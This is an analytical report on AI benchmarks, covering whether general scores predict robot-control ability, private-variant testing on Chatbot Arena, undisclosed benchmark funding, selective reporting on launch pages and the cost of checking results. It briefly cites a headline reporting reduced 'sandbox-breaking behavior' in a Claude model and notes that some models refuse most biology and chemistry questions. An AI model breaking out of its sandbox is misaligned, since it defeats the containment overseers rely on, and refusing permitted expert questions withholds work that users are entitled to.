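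Models with similar scores on a general test can score very differently on a robot test. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon are two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but Opus leads by 33 points on ManipScope, too large a gap to be luck with 240 attempts each. Argon scored higher on real robot arms, though, so the ManipScope result doesn't establish that Opus is the better robot controller. Conversely, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash are more than 60 points apart on ARC-AGI-3 but only five apart on ManipScope.

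Comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, may be more informative because Leet and colleagues tested both with the same robot and harness. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper without catching anything in 64% of its grasps, compared with 32% to 39% for Astra and two other strong models. It stacked the bowls in at most 25% of its attempts, compared with at least 70% for Astra. Yet MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that both models scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index. If this second-hand figure is right, the two have equal general scores but clearly unequal robot skill. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was far behind Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so whether they count as equally general depends on the test. Leet and colleagues also cite an experiment in which both models completed every attempt at an assembly task when they could write programs to control the arms.

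Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, and differences in the test conditions could account for much of the pattern:

- **Reasoning effort:** Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on the real arms with high effort and 48.3% with extra-high effort. That change is about as large as the gap between the best and worst scores in the column.
- **Time limits:** in ManipScope, the time Gemini 3.8 Flash spent generating replies counted towards its limit of 55 minutes. At 46 seconds per reply, it could make about 71 moves, although the rules allowed 120. For Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the clock stopped while the model was thinking.
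- **Marking:** a copy of GPT-6 Astra, one of the contestants, marked the videos of the real arms.
- **Ready-made functions:** Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, had twelve models write programs for robots. Average success rose steadily as the researchers replaced basic functions with more powerful ones that people had designed.

General scores and robot scores have risen together over time. On the real arms, the record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. But as with the six models in the earlier example, this shared trend doesn't show that general scores predict which model will control a robot best among models of the same age. A high general score also doesn't guarantee any useful control, as GPT-5.5's results on RoboDojo show.

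### Whether robot tests agree with each other

Even a perfect prediction of a score on one robot test might not hold for another. With the harness from Zhou and colleagues, Astra scored 76.0% on RoboTwin 2.0, 26.9% on RoboDojo, and only 11.1% on LIBERO-GeoMotion, a new test that requires careful turning and alignment. With a different harness, it succeeded in 92.1% of attempts on RoboMME, a test of memory (*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, 2026).

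These differences would matter less if systems kept the same order from test to test, but the results for trained policies are mixed. Three well-known policies appear on both RoboDojo and ManipScope:

| Policy | RoboDojo | ManipScope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DM0.5 | 19.3% | 34.1% |
| G0.5 | 14.9% | 40.4% |
| π0.5 | 6.9% | 31.4% |

π0.5 comes last on both, but the other two change places. Another policy, OpenWAM-α, beats π0.5 on both RoboDojo and RoboCasa GR1. This fits the earlier comparison of RoboLab with RoboArena, in which the two tests agreed about clear differences but not about close ones. Developers usually retrain a policy for each benchmark, so a change of order may reflect the training as much as the test.

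Policy rankings also change between categories of a single benchmark. Zhang and colleagues list RoboDojo results by category for the nine best trained policies. The rank correlation between generalization and long-horizon tasks is 0.80, but between precision and memory it is about zero. Including only the best policies probably lowers these figures, because a policy weak in every category wouldn't be among them. Still, a buyer who needs precise work can't rely on a policy's memory score to predict its precision.

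Two tests of memory can also give conflicting results. Astra trailed DM0.5 on RoboDojo's memory tasks in its first evaluation, but on RoboMME it scored 31 points higher than the best trained policy on the leaderboard. The two tests may measure different kinds of memory, but the harnesses and the trained policies also differed, and either could have contributed to the conflict.

ManipScope checks more strictly whether one score predicts another, because it measures the same policies in two ways. Li and colleagues replayed each starting layout several times, asking for a different object each time, and counted how often a policy went for the right object in every replay. With two objects, a robot that picks at random will get both requests right a quarter of the time, and one that always picks the same object never will. Across ten scenes, random picking would succeed on 16% of the starting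 layouts, compared with 3.9% for ten trained policies and 88% for an agent based on GPT-6.

Overall success was a poor guide to whether a policy could follow every request on a given starting layout. G0.5 had the highest overall success rate of the ten policies but followed every request on only one of its 100 layouts. StarVLA ranked eighth in overall success but second on this measure, with nine layouts. DM0.5 ranked fifth in overall success but had no such layouts. It struggled largely with choosing the object. When a language model made that choice and DM0.5 only moved the arms, the pair followed every request on 16 of 30 layouts.

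## How commercial priorities decide which benchmarks get attention

GPT-6 Astra leads on one robot test and Gemini 4 Argon on another, so each company can truthfully advertise a first place. Which of those results the public hears about depends partly on money. Money influences who funds a benchmark, who builds it, which scores each company publishes, and who else can afford to run the test and check the result. None of these influences requires cheating. The best-documented case, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, involves all four.

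### Chatbot Arena and the 27 private variants

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, as RoboArena does for robots. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between them, and one with an 11-point lead should win just under 52%. The company that now runs the site is called Arena, formerly LMArena.

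*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers tested several versions of a model under false names and published only the score of the version they released. In the three months before it released Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions, or 43 including those on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google tested ten in the same period, and the study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

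As with the public results in BEHAVIOR, picking the best of several scores raises a rating even when the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11. If a company entered 27 identical copies with that error, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine other models ranked between them.

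Arena correctly replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so they were not really different. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from such random differences.

Arena's better argument is that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. Suppose luck raises a model's rating by 22 points in its first 3,000 votes. After another 3,000 votes the rating would be about 11 points too high, and after 27,000 more only about two. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues report larger gains from a simulation, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed, and the conflict between them is another reason not to rely on them.

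Even a temporary advantage can be worth having, because newspapers report a new model's rank in the week it comes out, when it has the fewest votes. Few of them cover it again a month later.

Arena also argues that private testing benefits everyone by helping developers find their best model. That holds if customers get the version that wins the votes. But in April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered was customised to please voters and differed from the one it released for download. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the downloadable version to its tests and changed its rules.

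### Unequal access to the votes

Developers also get data from the contests. A company that runs its own model receives every request visitors send to that model and can use those requests to train its next one. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them.

Arena disputes a related figure, that open-source models received less than 9%, and puts the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how each side defines "open." Singh and colleagues count a model as fully open-source only if its developer releases more than the weights, and those models received 8.9%. Adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

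Some companies' models also appeared in contests more often than others. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That is sensible for a popular website, but it also gives the leading companies more data, which could help them stay ahead.

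The data is useful partly because visitors repeat themselves. About 7% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They then compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, and tested them on MMLU, a general knowledge exam:

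| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. Arena objects that the experiment doesn't show what would happen in the live contest, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge. The objection is fair about the size of the gain. ArenaHard's ranking of existing models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a model trained on this kind of request might do better with the AI judge than with people. Still, the experiment shows that a model can get much better at Arena's style of question without learning anything that helps on the exam.

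Retiring old models can also distort the ranking, because a retired model keeps a rating based on an older mixture of requests. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of requests in English fell from over 80% to nearly half in less than two years. In a simulation with four models and a changing mixture of tasks, retiring one halfway through altered the order of all four.

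The critics also had an interest in the outcome. Several work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the contest, and they disclose this in the paper. Arena points out that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Both sides had something to gain from being believed, which is a reason to give more weight to the scores and shares they agree on.

### A referee with paying contestants

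The site became a valuable business soon after the dispute. In May 2025 it raised $100 million at a $600 million valuation, according to Verdict's *Chatbot Arena secures $100m to enhance AI platform*. LMArena (2026) announced another $150 million in January at a $1.7 billion valuation. In October the company raised a further $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

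Its income comes from selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, a service it launched in September 2025. Sales were running at $30 million a year by December and $100 million by the following June. According to the January announcement, the companies it works with include OpenAI, Google and xAI, which all have models in its public ranking.

Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that issue bonds pay to have them rated. IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元* quotes Arena's view that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI. Nobody has shown that payments affect the public ranking, and Arena's rankings would soon lose their commercial value if it were caught selling places. Payments are more likely to influence what Arena measures. Its customers want to know which model people prefer for programming, law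 or medicine, so Arena has a good reason to build those rankings first.

The rules have improved in some respects. LMArena (2025) promised a public list of retired models, and marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model had received enough new votes after its release. Arena (2026) began letting developers list a model shortly before its public release if they confirm in writing that the listed and public versions are identical. If the versions turn out to differ, the site removes the model until it can test the public one. The 2026 rules also make most public models equally likely to appear, with exceptions for new and leading ones, whereas the 2025 rules favoured models with high scores.

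However, Arena didn't adopt the two changes that would have dealt with private testing directly. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and limit how many versions a developer could test, for example to three at a time. Under the 2026 rules, a developer can still test as many versions as the site has room for, and the site removes an unreleased model after privately giving its developer the results. A reader who sees a high score can't tell how many versions the developer tried.

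### Who pays for and builds the other tests

Collecting votes on a website costs little, but expert-written questions and robot demonstrations are expensive, and AI companies are among the few organisations willing to pay for them. The risk is that a company funds a benchmark that is also used to evaluate its own models.

FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, is the best-known example. Epoch AI published it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded the work. The funding became public on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, compared with about 2% for earlier models. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding sooner, and that it should have insisted on telling the mathematicians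 who wrote the problems.

This secrecy damaged trust in a score that may have been sound. Some later evidence suggests that the benchmark doesn't simply reward inside access. In OpenAI's launch figures for Astra, the model scores 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8%, even though its developer, Anthropic, did not fund the benchmark. Access might explain part of the ten-point gap, but it can't explain why both scores are so high.

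Scale AI, which made Humanity's Last Exam with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, sells training data and evaluations to chatbot companies but doesn't sell a competing chatbot. Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI in 2025. An exam that exposes gaps in models' expert knowledge is good publicity for a company that sells expert-written data. But the makers also offered $500,000 in prizes for questions, which few university departments could have done. The exam's known faults, such as errors in the answer key, have more to do with how the makers filtered and checked the questions than with who paid.

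Nvidia has a commercial interest in the BEHAVIOR Challenge because it benefits from more robot research on its software and chips, whichever team wins. The simulated homes run on Nvidia's Isaac Sim software, and one of the two example policies the organisers give entrants is Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. Another company, LightWheel, supplied demonstration data. The Decoder's *BEHAVIOR-1K is set to become for robotics what ImageNet was* reports that Jim Fan, a director of AI at Nvidia, welcomed the benchmark as the "hill-climbing signal" that robotics had lacked, meaning a score that researchers can steadily improve.

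The chores came from a survey, and there is no sign that Nvidia chose them. Nvidia's influence is more likely to come through the simulator, because a benchmark can include only tasks that its software can represent. Chores that depend on fine details of touch may be left out because they are hard to simulate, even if people want them done.

### Counting the rows on a release page

A company has the most freedom when it decides which scores to publish. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra has nine tables with 40 rows of results. Sorted by subject, they come out as follows:

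| Kind of test | Rows |
| --- | --- |
| Coding, computer use and cybersecurity | 14 |
| Office and other professional work | 6 |
| Exams and puzzles | 6 |
| Safety and honesty | 6 |
| Science and health | 5 |
| Finding information in very long texts | 2 |
| General index of several tests | 1 |
| Making images or videos | 0 |
| Physical tasks, real or simulated | 0 |

Some of these choices are debatable, but no reasonable sorting would change the last line. A test of transcribing string quartets counts as professional work because OpenAI lists it that way, and two versions of one programming test count as two rows.

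The count shows what OpenAI wanted customers to know about at launch, which was mostly programming and computer use. That makes sense for a company that sells programming agents. But the count doesn't measure what Astra can do. In the same month, outside researchers found that Astra beat 40 trained policies on RoboDojo, so the missing robot scores didn't reflect a weakness. The count also doesn't show whether OpenAI ran robot tests and left them out, or never ran them.

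Companies can also choose between scores on the same test, as OpenAI did when it reported Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 rather than the 62.7% from the standard harness. But the page also includes unfavorable results. In five of the 27 rows that include another company's model, Astra trails at least one competitor. It scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, and came fourth of six on Artificial Analysis's general index.

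The other 13 rows have no competitor's score. Three are tests of biology or medicinal chemistry, and OpenAI explains that the Claude Fable models refuse most of those questions. Nine of the 40 rows are tests that OpenAI describes as internal, so outsiders can't repeat them, though some of these include competitors' scores.

Two months later, by contrast, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentioned robotics in its second paragraph, among the new models' achievements. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* highlights scores on RoboDojo and three other benchmarks, which cover programming, business tasks and scientific research. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, compared with 29.8% for Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1.

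A robot test can evidently appear in a launch announcement when a general-purpose model does well on it. But the comparison with Astra needs care, because outside researchers had measured Astra at between 22% and 52% on RoboDojo with three different harnesses. Fable's lead would be 13 points instead of 35 against the highest of those scores, and nobody knows what Fable would score with the harness that produced it.

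Robot makers have the opposite incentive. The success rates that Figure published for its Helix 2.5 model are all for household chores, and customers who want a robot for chores have no reason to ask about its academic knowledge. Someone who counted only the results in robot companies' announcements would think physical ability was the main subject of AI research.

### What it costs to check a score

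When a company publishes a surprising result, other researchers can check it only if they can afford to run the test. Larchenko and colleagues report that a full evaluation of their trained policy on BEHAVIOR's 100 simulated household tasks, with ten attempts at each, took about 20 hours on eight machines and cost about $300. They put the cost of one attempt by Astra at tens of dollars. At an assumed $30 each, 1,000 attempts by Astra would cost $30,000, a hundred times as much.

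Tests on real robots are harder to price because the costs depend on the robot, the premises and the staff. If each attempt, including tidying up, took one person ten minutes at $30 an hour, wages would come to $5 per attempt, or $5,000 for 1,000 attempts. A $50,000 robot that wore out after 10,000 attempts would add another $5 per attempt. Renting homes for the tests would add more.

| Test | Approximate cost per question or attempt |
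| --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 | $1 |
| Simulated chore, trained policy | $0.30 |
| Simulated chore, GPT-6 Astra | Tens of dollars |
| Real chore, trained policy | $10 plus premises (on the assumptions above) |

An attempt at simulated housework by a trained policy therefore costs less than a question on a written exam. On these figures, an attempt by Astra in a simulator costs more than an attempt by a trained policy on a real robot, so the model can be more expensive than the robot body.

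Running costs matter far more to universities and small teams than to large AI companies. Even $30,000 is trivial for a large company, so cost can't explain why one would leave physical tests off a release page. Larchenko and colleagues, the only independent team in the top ten of the 2026 challenge, say they couldn't afford to train several specialised versions of their policy. Their main training run used about 2,200 hours of processor time, which would cost about $6,700 at an assumed $3 an hour, more than the first prize of $5,000. A team needs a sponsor or a strong personal interest to enter such a contest, which helps explain why companies fill most of the top places.

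### The case for following the customers

There is a case for letting customers decide what matters. A hospital choosing software to summarise patients' records doesn't need to know how well the model controls a robot. If millions of people use AI to write programs and very few use it to control robots, an improvement in programming helps more people now. Sales also provide a check that researchers' preferences don't, since customers notice when a model with an excellent score can't do their work.

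Companies sometimes pay for better tests of their own products too. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark measures how many of 1,829 published software flaws a model can find. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Since the flaws are public, a model's training data might include descriptions of some of them.

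OpenAI dealt with the same worry by building a new test from flaws that were at most three months old. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the older test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but scored 39.0% on the new one. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or 11.5% when allowed more steps. The new test may be harder, and some of its 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit in the required way, so the drop isn't a measure of memorisation. Still, OpenAI paid for the test and published the result, even though it made its own model look less perfect.

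Customers can also supply evidence. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for flaws. The endorsement appeared in the launch publicity and was not a neutral trial, but the work was real and Mozilla had its own reasons to care whether the flaws existed.

OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, most fully reflects the customer's view. It covers 44 occupations, chosen by total wages from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Others in the same occupation then compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge which is better or rate them equal.

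GDPval tests useful work more directly than an exam question with a one-word answer. In the first results OpenAI published, a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, came top, matching or beating human professionals on just under half of the tasks. Each model gets a complete assignment and hands in a single piece of work, so the format leaves out much of a real job. It can test whether a model writes an excellent nursing care plan, for example, but not whether it would notice the patient getting worse.

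The larger omission is physical jobs, which GDPval deliberately excludes. An occupation qualifies only if at least 60% of its tasks involve no physical work. This rules out jobs such as dishwasher and roofer's helper, both of which were in Nilsson's employment test, regardless of how much they contribute to the economy. A high score therefore means that a model is good at desk work, but GDPval does not test the rest of the labour market.

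Adding manual occupations would correct only part of this, because wages are a poor guide to the value of housework. People who cook and clean in their own homes aren't paid for it, and GDP doesn't count this work.
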